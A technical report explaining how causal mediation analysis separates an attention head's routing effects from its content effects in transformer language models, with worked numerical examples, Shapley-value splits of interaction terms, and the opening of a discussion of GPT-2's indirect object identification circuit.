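# Separating routing influence from content influence when attributing transformer behaviour to inputs

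## What attention heads do and what mediation analysis measures

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head sets weights that determine how much it reads from each position (its routing) and copies information from the positions it reads (its content). An input token can change the output through either a head's routing or its content. Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods that epidemiologists and statisticians developed to separate the paths by which a treatment affects a patient. It gives exact definitions of how much of an effect travels by each path.

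Given the prompt "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Rome. Boris lives in", a capable model continues with "Rome". Changing the last "Boris" to "Anna" changes the continuation to "Paris", although both cities are still in the same positions. Changing "Rome" to "Oslo" instead changes the continuation to "Oslo", although the model still attends to the same position. Because either edit changes the answer, a method that gives each token one importance score will score both "Boris" and "Rome" highly, without showing that "Boris" selected a position and "Rome" filled it. The difference matters most when the model gets something wrong. A model that answers "Paris" to the original prompt may have one of two different faults. It may have attended to the wrong person's city, or it may have attended to the right position and copied the wrong thing.

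### Inside one attention head

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every position in the text. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper treats it as a communication channel that layers use to pass information to one another and that does no processing itself.

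Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i just before a given head acts. The head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the head's computation at position i as follows.

1. The head computes a query for the position it will write to, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and a key for every position j up to and including i, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ.
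2. It scores each of those positions by the dot product of query and key, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128).
3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running over the positions up to i. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head computes a value for each position, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ, and takes the weighted average, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
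5. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

In one line, the head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

to xᵢ. Several heads do this side by side in each layer, and their outputs simply add up. A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own, so in a transformer of this kind only the attention heads move information between positions. Most models also rescale the vectors before each of these steps. Elhage and colleagues leave this "layer normalisation" out of their equations, because neighbouring weights can absorb it up to a variable scaling factor.

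The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so raising one position's score lowers the weights on the others. Suppose the position of "Rome" has a score of 2.2, the position of "Paris" has a score of 0, and all other scores are far lower. The weights on the two cities are then about 0.9 and 0.1. If an edit to the prompt raises the score of "Paris" to 2.2, each city gets a weight of about one half. "Rome" loses almost half its weight even though its own score hasn't changed. A token can therefore affect how much a head copies from one position by increasing the attention on another.

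The four matrices work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K affect the result only through their product, which turns two residual-stream vectors into a score. Elhage and colleagues call this the QK circuit. W_V and W_O likewise work only as a product, the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes if it attends to a given position. Elhage and colleagues separate the two circuits with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every head's attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns fixed. For a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity in the first run was in the routing.

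Elhage and colleagues also found a kind of error that follows from this two-part structure. They studied small one-layer models whose heads had learned patterns such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit can make an attended "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending, so a single head that learns both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often. They compare this limitation to writing a function of three words, f(a, b, c), as a product f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c).

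The head computes the key and the value with separate matrices, but both take the residual stream at "keep" as input. Replacing "keep" with another word therefore changes both where the head attends and what it copies, so separate weights do not by themselves separate a token's influence on routing from its influence on content.

A token can influence a head through the query at the position that reads, the key at a position the head might read from, or the value, which is what the head copies. Queries and keys belong to routing, and values belong to content. In the prompt about Anna and Boris, suppose that one head does the lookup from the final "in". The last "Boris" then affects the query, the "Boris" of the second sentence affects the key, and "Rome" supplies the value. Heads in earlier layers must already have moved information from the last "Boris" to the final "in", so that the query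 there can match Boris's city, and from the second sentence's "Boris" to the position of "Rome", so that the key there marks the city as his.

### Attribution, prompts and patching

Input attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to a particular output. Ferrando and colleagues describe two large families of methods. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding, and score the token by the size of the gradient or by the gradient's dot product with the embedding. A refinement called integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. Perturbation methods remove or disturb a token and record how far the probability of the output falls. In their ordinary form, both families let a change affect queries, keys and values together, and return one number per token.

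An effect is always a comparison. The prompt a researcher wants to explain is the clean prompt, and the prompt to compare it with is the baseline, which much of the literature calls "corrupted". The choice of baseline determines which question the experiment answers. A baseline that replaces the last "Boris" with "Anna" tests the effect of looking up a different person, and one that replaces "Rome" with "Oslo" tests the effect of a different city in the same place. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. Some researchers use no second prompt and instead replace a part of the model's internal state with zeros, with an average over many inputs, or with a noisy version of itself. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that these are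 conceptually distinct operations and will pick out different components as important.

To measure the change between two prompts, researchers need a single number for the output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Anything that raises all logits equally cancels out. The logit difference also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1, so the logit difference between "he" and "she" rose from about −2.0 to 2.6. Because logits are a linear function of the final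 residual stream, each head's direct contribution to the difference is one term in a sum, apart from the last rescaling step.

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is the basic experiment on a model's internals. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal activation, such as a head's output or attention pattern. They then run the model on the other prompt, replace the same activation with the saved one, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure the change in the logit difference. If putting the clean activation into the baseline run moves the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the activation carries something that matters for the choice. Patching clean into baseline generally measures a different effect from patching baseline into clean.

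### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains mediation with a drug that treats a disease and also causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator, a variable that the treatment affects and that affects the outcome. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the combined effect of the drug and the extra aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to eliminate the headache side effect needs to know how much of the benefit would remain.

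Let a be 1 if the patient receives the drug and 0 if not. Let M(a) be the amount of aspirin the patient would take given drug status a, and let Y(a, m) be the outcome with drug status a and aspirin intake m. The values of Y are called potential outcomes because each patient has one for every combination of a and m but experiences only one. The four standard effects for a single patient are differences between these potential outcomes.

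- The total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The drug changes and the aspirin follows.
- The controlled direct effect at level m is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). The drug changes while the aspirin stays at a dose that the experimenter has chosen.
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The drug changes while the aspirin stays at whatever this patient would take without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The patient gets no drug, but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

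For a population, each effect is an average over patients. The list has no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl explains, holding the aspirin constant blocks the route through aspirin, but holding a variable constant can't block the direct route from drug to recovery. Pearl recalls that before the 2001 definition, the concept of an indirect effect seemed to have no operational meaning.

Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the natural direct effect as the "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Robins and Richardson (2010) recount in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that Pearl adopted this definition and renamed the effect. Pearl also gave a general account of when these effects can be identified from data in nonlinear systems.

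In medicine, the difficult term is Y(1, M(0)), the outcome if a person took the drug but had the aspirin intake they would have had without it. Robins and Richardson explain that observing it directly would require withholding the treatment, recording the mediator, returning the person to their state before the experiment, and then giving the treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. That is usually impossible, most clearly when the outcome is death. Epidemiologists instead have to estimate the average from groups of people, which requires independence assumptions that, as Robins and Richardson show, no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could refute. In a transformer, a researcher can compute Y(1, M(0)) exactly for every prompt by patching, which means running the model on the baseline prompt, saving the mediator, and then running the model on the clean prompt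 with the saved value in place.

### "Pure", "total" and "natural"

The definitions need care because the natural direct and indirect effects can both be 0 even when a treatment works. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If we also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the patient recovers only with both. Counting recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0 because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug fails without aspirin. The natural indirect effect is also 0 because aspirin fails without the drug.

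Both natural effects measure a change from the untreated state, in which the other factor is always absent. We can also measure each effect with the other factor present. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a biostatistics article, calls an effect "pure" if the other factor has its untreated value and "total" if that factor has its treated value.

| Effect | Definition | Value for this patient |
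|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, no aspirin | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Controlled direct effect, with aspirin | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 1 |

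The total effect always equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect, and also the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. Pearl's theorem is equivalent, but uses a direct effect measured backwards, from treated to untreated. The two pure effects add up to the total effect only if the interaction between the factors is zero, as it is in any linear system.

The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in the interpretability literature. Pearl's version keeps the treatment at its reference value, so it is the pure indirect effect in the table. Vig and colleagues, who brought mediation analysis to transformers, followed Pearl by leaving the prompt unchanged and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the edited prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) use the term for Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the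 total indirect effect, and note the clash in a footnote. They follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who reserves "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity, and they prefer this usage because it fits the kind of patching that is now more common. Both conventions are respectable, but readers can't assume that the natural indirect effects reported in two papers on attention heads are comparable. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two quantities can rank the heads of one model in very different orders.

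From here on, this report therefore uses "pure" and "total", and uses "natural" only when discussing a source's own usage. "Pure" means that the other factor is at its baseline value, and "total" means that it is at its clean value. "Total effect", without "direct" or "indirect", still means the whole change in the output.

When mediation analysis is applied to attention, the treatment is the change from baseline to clean prompt, the outcome is the logit difference, and the mediator is the attention pattern. Vig and colleagues set up one of their experiments this way. Their prompts included "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model might continue with "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) or "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and used the attention weights from that last word as the mediator. For a single head, an indirect effect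 through the attention pattern is a routing effect. The direct effect, which comes from changing what the head copies while holding the pattern fixed, is a content effect.

Suppose that a single head determines the output for the prompt about Anna and Boris. If the baseline changes only the last name, to "Anna", the cities are the same in both prompts and the whole effect is routing. If it changes only "Rome", to "Oslo", the head attends to the same position in both prompts and the whole effect is content. With both edits, the baseline is "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Oslo. Anna lives in", and the outcome is the logit of "Rome". Restoring only the clean attention pattern makes the head attend to "Oslo". Restoring only the clean content puts "Rome" back in the text, but the head still attends to "Paris". Neither change alone raises the logit of "Rome", but together they produce the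 full increase, as the drug and the aspirin did for Pearl's patient.

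## Splitting one head's effect into routing, content and interaction

In the prompt with both edits, restoring only the clean attention pattern had no effect on "Rome", and neither did restoring only the clean content. In other cases, each factor has some effect of its own, and the two together have a further effect. Four outputs are enough to separate these three effects.

### The two-by-two decomposition

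Assume again that a single head determines the output. Let Y(i, j) be the output when the head takes its routing from prompt i and its content from prompt j, where 0 is the baseline prompt and 1 is the clean one. Y(0, 0) and Y(1, 1) are the ordinary outputs on the two prompts. The hybrid Y(1, 0) comes from applying the clean run's attention pattern to the baseline run's values, and the hybrid Y(0, 1) comes from the reverse. If the model has other components, they must stay in the same state for all four outputs, or their changes would mix with the head's.

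Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, use the same arrangement to build intuition. They ask the reader to imagine that a treatment is two treatments, one that acts only through the mediator and one that produces all the other effects. Patients always get both or neither, but a head's routing and content can come from different runs.

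The effects follow from the four outputs by subtraction:

- Total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- Pure content effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- Pure routing effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Taking both pure effects away from the total effect leaves

Interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0),

and therefore

Total effect = pure content effect + pure routing effect + interaction.

This identity holds for any head and any way of measuring the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply it on a larger scale, treating a whole component of the model as one factor and everything that bypasses it as the other.

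We can also write the interaction as a difference between two routing effects, [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]. This is the extra effect that changing the routing has once the content is clean. Swapping the two middle terms gives [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] − [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)], the extra effect that changing the content has once the routing is clean. The two expressions are equal, so we can't use the arithmetic to justify crediting the interaction to one factor rather than the other.

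### Why the interaction survives a linear readout

Suppose now that the output is a linear function of what the head writes, as the logit difference is when no later layer intervenes and we leave out the last rescaling step. Each position p then matters only through one number, cₚ, which is what the head would contribute to the output if it put all its attention on p. In the notation of the head's computation, cₚ = w · W_O W_V xₚ, where w is the vector that reads the logit difference off the residual stream. Below, "value" means this number. The head's output is a weighted sum of the values,

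Y(i, j) = Σₚ Aₚ(i) cₚ(j),

and putting this into the formula for the interaction gives

Interaction = Σₚ [Aₚ(1) − Aₚ(0)] × [cₚ(1) − cₚ(0)].

At each position, the interaction is the change in attention times the change in value.

For example, suppose a head reads from four positions, one of which is the source. The source gets attention 0.2 and has value 1 in the baseline prompt, and gets attention 0.8 and has value 3 in the clean prompt. The other three positions have value 0 in both prompts, so they add nothing to the output.

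| | Baseline content (value 1) | Clean content (value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline routing (attention 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Clean routing (attention 0.8) | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The total effect is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2. The pure content effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the pure routing effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The remaining 1.2 is the interaction, which equals the change in attention times the change in value, 0.6 × 2.

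We can picture the output as the area of a rectangle whose width is the attention and whose height is the value. The rectangle grows from 0.2 by 1 to 0.8 by 3. Increasing only the height adds a strip of area 0.4, and increasing only the width adds a strip of area 0.6. The remaining growth, an area of 1.2, is the corner between the two strips, which appears only if both sides grow.

So the size of the content effect depends on the attention weight. Changing the source's value from 1 to 3 adds 0.4 to the output if attention stays at 0.2, and 1.6 if it stays at 0.8. Likewise, raising attention from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 if the value stays at 1, and 1.8 if it stays at 3.

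A head multiplies attention and values, so they interact even if everything downstream is linear, as in this example. When patching whole components, by contrast, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and its bypass vanishes if everything downstream is affine (linear apart from an added constant), because the two add their outputs to the same residual stream.

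The interaction inside a head is zero if either the attention pattern or the values are the same for both prompts. It is also zero if attention changes only at positions whose values stay the same, or if all the values change by the same amount. In the last case, the interaction is that amount multiplied by the sum of the changes in attention, which is zero because the attention weights sum to one for both prompts.

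If the output is not linear in the head's contribution, the identity still holds but the sizes of its terms change. Suppose the outputs in the table are logit differences and the model chooses between only two tokens. The probability of the first token is then about 0.55 with nothing clean, 0.65 with clean content, 0.69 with clean routing and 0.92 with both. The total effect on probability is 0.37, made up of 0.10 from pure content, 0.14 from pure routing and 0.13 from interaction. Interaction is therefore about 36 percent of the total effect on the probability scale, compared with 55 percent on the logit scale. The head does the same thing in both cases, so the share due to interaction means little unless the scale is given.

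### Four parts when attention is pinned

A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the content while holding attention at a level the researcher chooses. With uniform attention, each of the four positions gets 0.25, so the effect here is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. This differs from both the pure content effect of 0.4 and the total content effect of 1.6.

One of Pearl's examples suggests why someone might want a direct effect that doesn't depend on circumstances. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's total effect therefore varies with marital status and anything else that changes a woman's chance of becoming pregnant, while its direct effect is a stable biological relationship that carries over from one population to another. Similarly, fixing attention at the uniform pattern lets a researcher compare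 what a token supplies across prompts of the same length, regardless of how strongly the head attended to the token in each.

VanderWeele's four-way decomposition connects this pinned effect to the others. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* builds on his decomposition and gives the formulas for any reference level of the mediator. The table below uses that article's names for the parts. Here, the treatment is the change of prompt and the mediator is the attention on the source.

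| Part | For this head | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | pinned attention × change in value = 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 |
| Reference interaction | (baseline attention − pinned attention) × change in value = (0.2 − 0.25) × 2 | −0.1 |
| Mediated interaction | change in attention × change in value = 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
| Pure indirect effect | change in attention × baseline value = 0.6 × 1 | 0.6 |

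The sum is 0.5 − 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.2, which is again the total effect. The mediated interaction is the interaction from the two-by-two decomposition, and the pure indirect effect is the pure routing effect. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction add up to the pure content effect of 0.4. The reference interaction corrects for pinning the attention at a level other than its baseline, and it's negative here because 0.25 is slightly above the baseline.

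Only the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction depend on the pinned attention value. With attention pinned at 0.2, they are 0.4 and 0. With attention pinned at 0.8, they are 1.6 and −1.2, and the reference interaction cancels the mediated interaction. Reporting the sum of both interaction terms as "the interaction" therefore gives 1.1 for the uniform pattern, 1.2 for the baseline pattern and 0 for the clean pattern, from the same two prompts. The two-by-two decomposition avoids this dependence because it uses only attention patterns that the model produced.

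### A token that only steers

In the example above, attention and value both changed at one position. A token can also have a large effect on the output without contributing any content. Suppose a head reads from two names, Anna and Boris, and the output is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Boris". The value is +1 at Anna's position and −1 at Boris's. A third token, u, is the pronoun "they" in the baseline prompt and "she" in the clean one. The head never attends to u, and u doesn't change the values at the names. But earlier heads have carried information about u to the position where this head forms its query, so the head splits its attention between Anna and Boris 0.5/0.5 with "they" and 0.9/0.1 with "she".

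The baseline output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the clean output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Since the values are the same in both prompts, the pure content effect and the interaction are both zero, and routing accounts for the whole effect of 0.8. Only the token u differs between the prompts, so 0.8 is also the effect of u.

If we freeze the attention, treating 0.9 and 0.1 as constants, and score each token by its contribution, Anna gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, Boris gets 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, and u gets 0. These scores add up to the output, 0.8, so a check that they account for all of it would pass. If we keep the attention frozen but score each token by how much its contribution changes from the baseline prompt, the names get 0 too, because their content hasn't changed. The scores then add up to 0 and miss the whole effect.

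The content effect is correctly zero, but it doesn't measure how much u matters. It is zero because changing "they" to "she" leaves this head's output the same, whatever level attention is fixed at.

### How the softmax ties positions together

The effect of u on the output in this example depends on the two names' values as much as on u. If both names had value +1, u would still shift the head's attention, but the output would be 1 however that attention was divided, so u would have no effect on it. If Boris's value were 0 instead of −1, the same shift in attention would move the output from 0.5 to 0.9, and u's effect would be 0.4 instead of 0.8.

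Because a head's weights sum to one, a change in routing always exchanges some content for other content, and its effect depends on the difference between the two. For small changes there is an exact formula. If sₚ is the score of position p before the softmax, then

∂Y/∂sₚ = Aₚ (cₚ − Y).

A head's output is the average of the values at all positions, weighted by attention. Raising a position's score moves the output toward that position's value, in proportion to the attention the position already has and to the gap between its value and the current output. Because every value enters the average, editing one can change the routing influence of all the other positions.

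The four-position head also shows this. Suppose the three other positions have value 1 in both prompts instead of 0. All four positions then have value 1 in the baseline prompt, so moving attention to the source changes nothing, and the pure routing effect falls from 0.6 to 0. If the other positions have value 2, the pure routing effect is −0.6, because attention moves from positions with value 2 to a source with value 1. In every case, the attention on the source goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The interaction also stays at 1.2, because it depends only on how values change between the prompts, and the other positions' values don't change.

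In input attribution, the interaction can therefore depend on two different tokens. Suppose that editing a steering token causes the whole rise in attention from 0.2 to 0.8, and editing the source token causes the whole rise in value from 1 to 3. The first edit alone adds 0.6, the second alone adds 0.4, and the remaining 1.2 appears only with both edits. A method that must give each token one score has to assign that 1.2 to one of the tokens or split it between them.

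Steering tokens can also interact with one another. Token u shifts the attention from an even split to 0.9/0.1 by opening a gap of about 2.2 between the scores of the two names. If a second token, t, widens the gap by the same amount in the same direction, either token alone raises the output from 0 to 0.8, but the two together raise it to only about 0.98. One token already gives Anna 0.9 of the attention, so the other has little left to move. This interaction is within routing and involves no change in content, so it doesn't appear in the interaction term of the two-by-two decomposition.

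### Who gets the interaction?

Many readers will want one number for routing and one for content. For the four-position head, there are three ways to get them, besides reporting the interaction separately.

| Treatment of the interaction | Content | Routing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to routing | 0.4 | 1.8 | – |
| All of it goes to content | 1.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Half goes to each | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
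| Separate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

This choice determines which factor looks more important. Routing is more than four times as large as content in the first row and less than half as large in the second.

The case for assigning the interaction to one side is that the research question often determines which side. For a researcher who takes a direct effect for granted and asks whether there is also a mediated effect, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, which puts the interaction on the mediated side. For a head, someone who already knows that the content changed and wants to know what the change in routing added should report 0.4 for content and 1.8 for routing. By the same reasoning, someone who takes the change in routing for granted should report 0.6 for routing and 1.6 for content. Where the question favours neither side, Nguyen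 and colleagues would show both decompositions. They think the two answers expose an arbitrary assumption in the original question rather than a weakness of the method. The assumption is that the total effect consists of two separate effects that don't interact.

The same logic applies to repairs. An engineer who can correct only the attention pattern in a faulty run needs the pure routing effect, with the faulty run as the baseline. An engineer who wants to know how much a working run would lose if its attention pattern failed needs the total routing effect.

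The general reason for preferring the mediated side in medicine doesn't carry over to attention heads. In medicine, one can argue that the interaction arises only because the treatment changed the mediator, so it should count as mediated. In a head, the interaction depends equally on a change in attention and a change in value, and neither comes first because the head computes its queries, keys and values in parallel from the same residual stream.

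An equal split avoids choosing a side. It is the two-factor case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine switching the two factors from baseline to clean one at a time. If content switches first, it adds 0.4 and routing then adds 1.8. If routing switches first, it adds 0.6 and content then adds 1.6. The Shapley value averages over the two orders:

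- Content share = ½ [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + ½ [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] = ½ (0.4 + 1.6) = 1.0
- Routing share = ½ [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + ½ [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = ½ (0.6 + 1.8) = 1.2

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, use these formulas to study how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. They take the queries and keys from either an ordinary run or one in which the examples can't attend to each other, and independently take the values from either run. They split the gain equally to avoid imposing an arbitrary order. The two shares always sum to the total gain, although the paper states this only for additive effects.

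The best argument for the equal split is that it's the only rule with certain attractive properties. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, lists the four axioms that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: factors that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares.
- Null player: a factor that never changes the output gets nothing.
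- Additivity: if the output is a sum of two quantities, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Additivity is convenient for logit differences because a head's share for the "Rome" logit minus its share for the "Paris" logit equals its share for the difference between the two logits.

Koh studies a problem in economics that has the same arithmetic. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each split the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in the groups' characteristics and a part due to differences in pay for the same characteristics. In a linear model, a group's average wage is a sum of characteristics times coefficients, much as a head's output is a sum of values times attention weights. Koh shows that in the linear case the Shapley split is the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition with coefficients halfway between the two groups'. For the head, the content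 share is therefore the effect of changing the value with attention held halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The routing share is the effect of changing attention with the value held halfway between 1 and 3, which is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Koh then divides one factor's share among its members with the Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The same method could divide the routing share among tokens. In the example with two steering tokens, u and t, routing gets about 0.98, and each token gets half of that, about 0.49, because the two are interchangeable. Clean and baseline prompts of equal length can be paired token by token, so a researcher can build prompts that mix tokens from both and run them, though some may read oddly. The people in Koh's groups aren't paired, so Koh has to decide how to combine some characteristics from one group with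 the rest from another.

An equal split can nonetheless hide what a head does. Suppose that two positions have value 0 in the baseline prompt and values +1 and −1 in the clean prompt, while the attention on them goes from 0.7/0.3 to 0.3/0.7. The change in content adds 0.4 to the output under the baseline routing and subtracts 0.4 under the clean routing, so its Shapley share is 0. Routing gets the total effect of −0.4, although changing the routing alone does nothing. Effects can also reverse like this outside neural networks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, a result that an average effect near zero would summarise poorly.

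The economist Martin Biewen argued in 2012 for keeping the interaction separate. According to Naszodi's *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), he gave two reasons. Keeping it separate requires no assumption about which factor changed first, and the interaction represents a joint effect that can't be divided between the factors. Naszodi gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. The pleasure of drinking it isn't an effect of the water alone just because the water was added last.

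Naszodi also shows how much the choice can matter with real data. The study uses census data from the United States and four European countries to explain changes in the share of couples with the same level of education. The factors are people's preferences and the supply of potential partners at each level. For Romania between 1977 and 2011, the effect of changing preferences is clearly negative, and the interaction is positive and about as large. Assigning the interaction to preferences makes their effect look negligible. For 1977 to 1992 alone, the same assignment turns the effect from negative to positive. In the American and Portuguese data, the choice makes little difference. The interaction has to be computed to find out which countries' results depend on the choice.

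Some researchers go further and treat the interaction as a finding in itself. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue from three hypothetical examples that it can carry important clinical information, and criticise statisticians for often regarding it as a nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues similarly consider the interaction a diagnostic for transformers, because a large one indicates that a component's measured importance depends on the state of the rest of the model. Inside a head, a large positive interaction means that attention shifted towards positions whose values rose, and a large negative one means that it shifted away from them.

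The pure effects depend on which prompt is the baseline, even when the interaction is kept separate. If the clean and baseline prompts of the four-position head swap roles, the total effect becomes −2.2, the pure content effect −1.6 and the pure routing effect −1.8, while the interaction is still +1.2. The Shapley shares only change sign, to −1.0 and −1.2. This makes the equal split reasonable for averages over many pairs of prompts in which neither prompt is the natural baseline. In most other cases it is better to report the three separate numbers and state the baseline, because a reader can work out every row of the table from 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 but cannot recover those numbers from the Shapley shares of 1.0 and 1.2.

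## Routing and content across many layers

The two-by-two decomposition describes one head in isolation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and each head writes into a residual stream that later heads read. A later head may copy what an earlier head wrote, or use it to form a query or key, in which case the earlier head's content becomes part of the later head's routing. Adding up the content effects of all 144 heads therefore doesn't give the model's content effect, because some of that content affects the output only by changing where later heads attend.

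### Query, key and value composition

When a later head reads an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues say that the two heads compose. They distinguish three kinds of composition by the matrix that does the reading:

- Query composition: W_Q reads the earlier output, which changes where the later head attends from that position.
- Key composition: W_K reads it, which changes how much attention that position attracts.
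- Value composition: W_V reads it, which changes what the later head copies from that position.

Two heads linked by value composition still only move information. If one head copies from position 2 to position 6 with weight 0.8, and a later head copies from position 6 to position 9 with weight 0.5, the pair copies from position 2 to position 9 with weight 0.4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of the two OV circuits. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's dot product and softmax.

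The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated text. If "Nathan" appeared earlier and the text now reads "N", the head predicts "athan". A head in an earlier layer first copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of "athan" records that "N" came before. The induction head's key at that position matches its query from the current "N", so the head attends there and its OV circuit copies "athan". The earlier head moved the identity of "N" as content, but the induction head uses it only to determine where it attends.

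Elhage and colleagues also estimate how strongly heads compose from the weights alone. They multiply the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK or OV matrix and divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two factors. The ratio is small when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head hardly reads. It measures what the earlier head could pass to the later one, so finding out what it actually passes for a given prompt takes an experiment.

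### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, using text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3 percent of cases. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats.

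There are two natural ways to solve the task, according to TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to study model internals. The model could collect both names at the final "to" and then delete the repeated one, or it could stop a copying head from attending to the repeated name in the first place. GPT-2 small uses the second method. Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 heads in seven groups, five of which form the main route:

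| Heads (layers, counted from 0) | Write at | Attend mainly to | Later input that reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads (2, 4) | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | keys of the Induction Heads |
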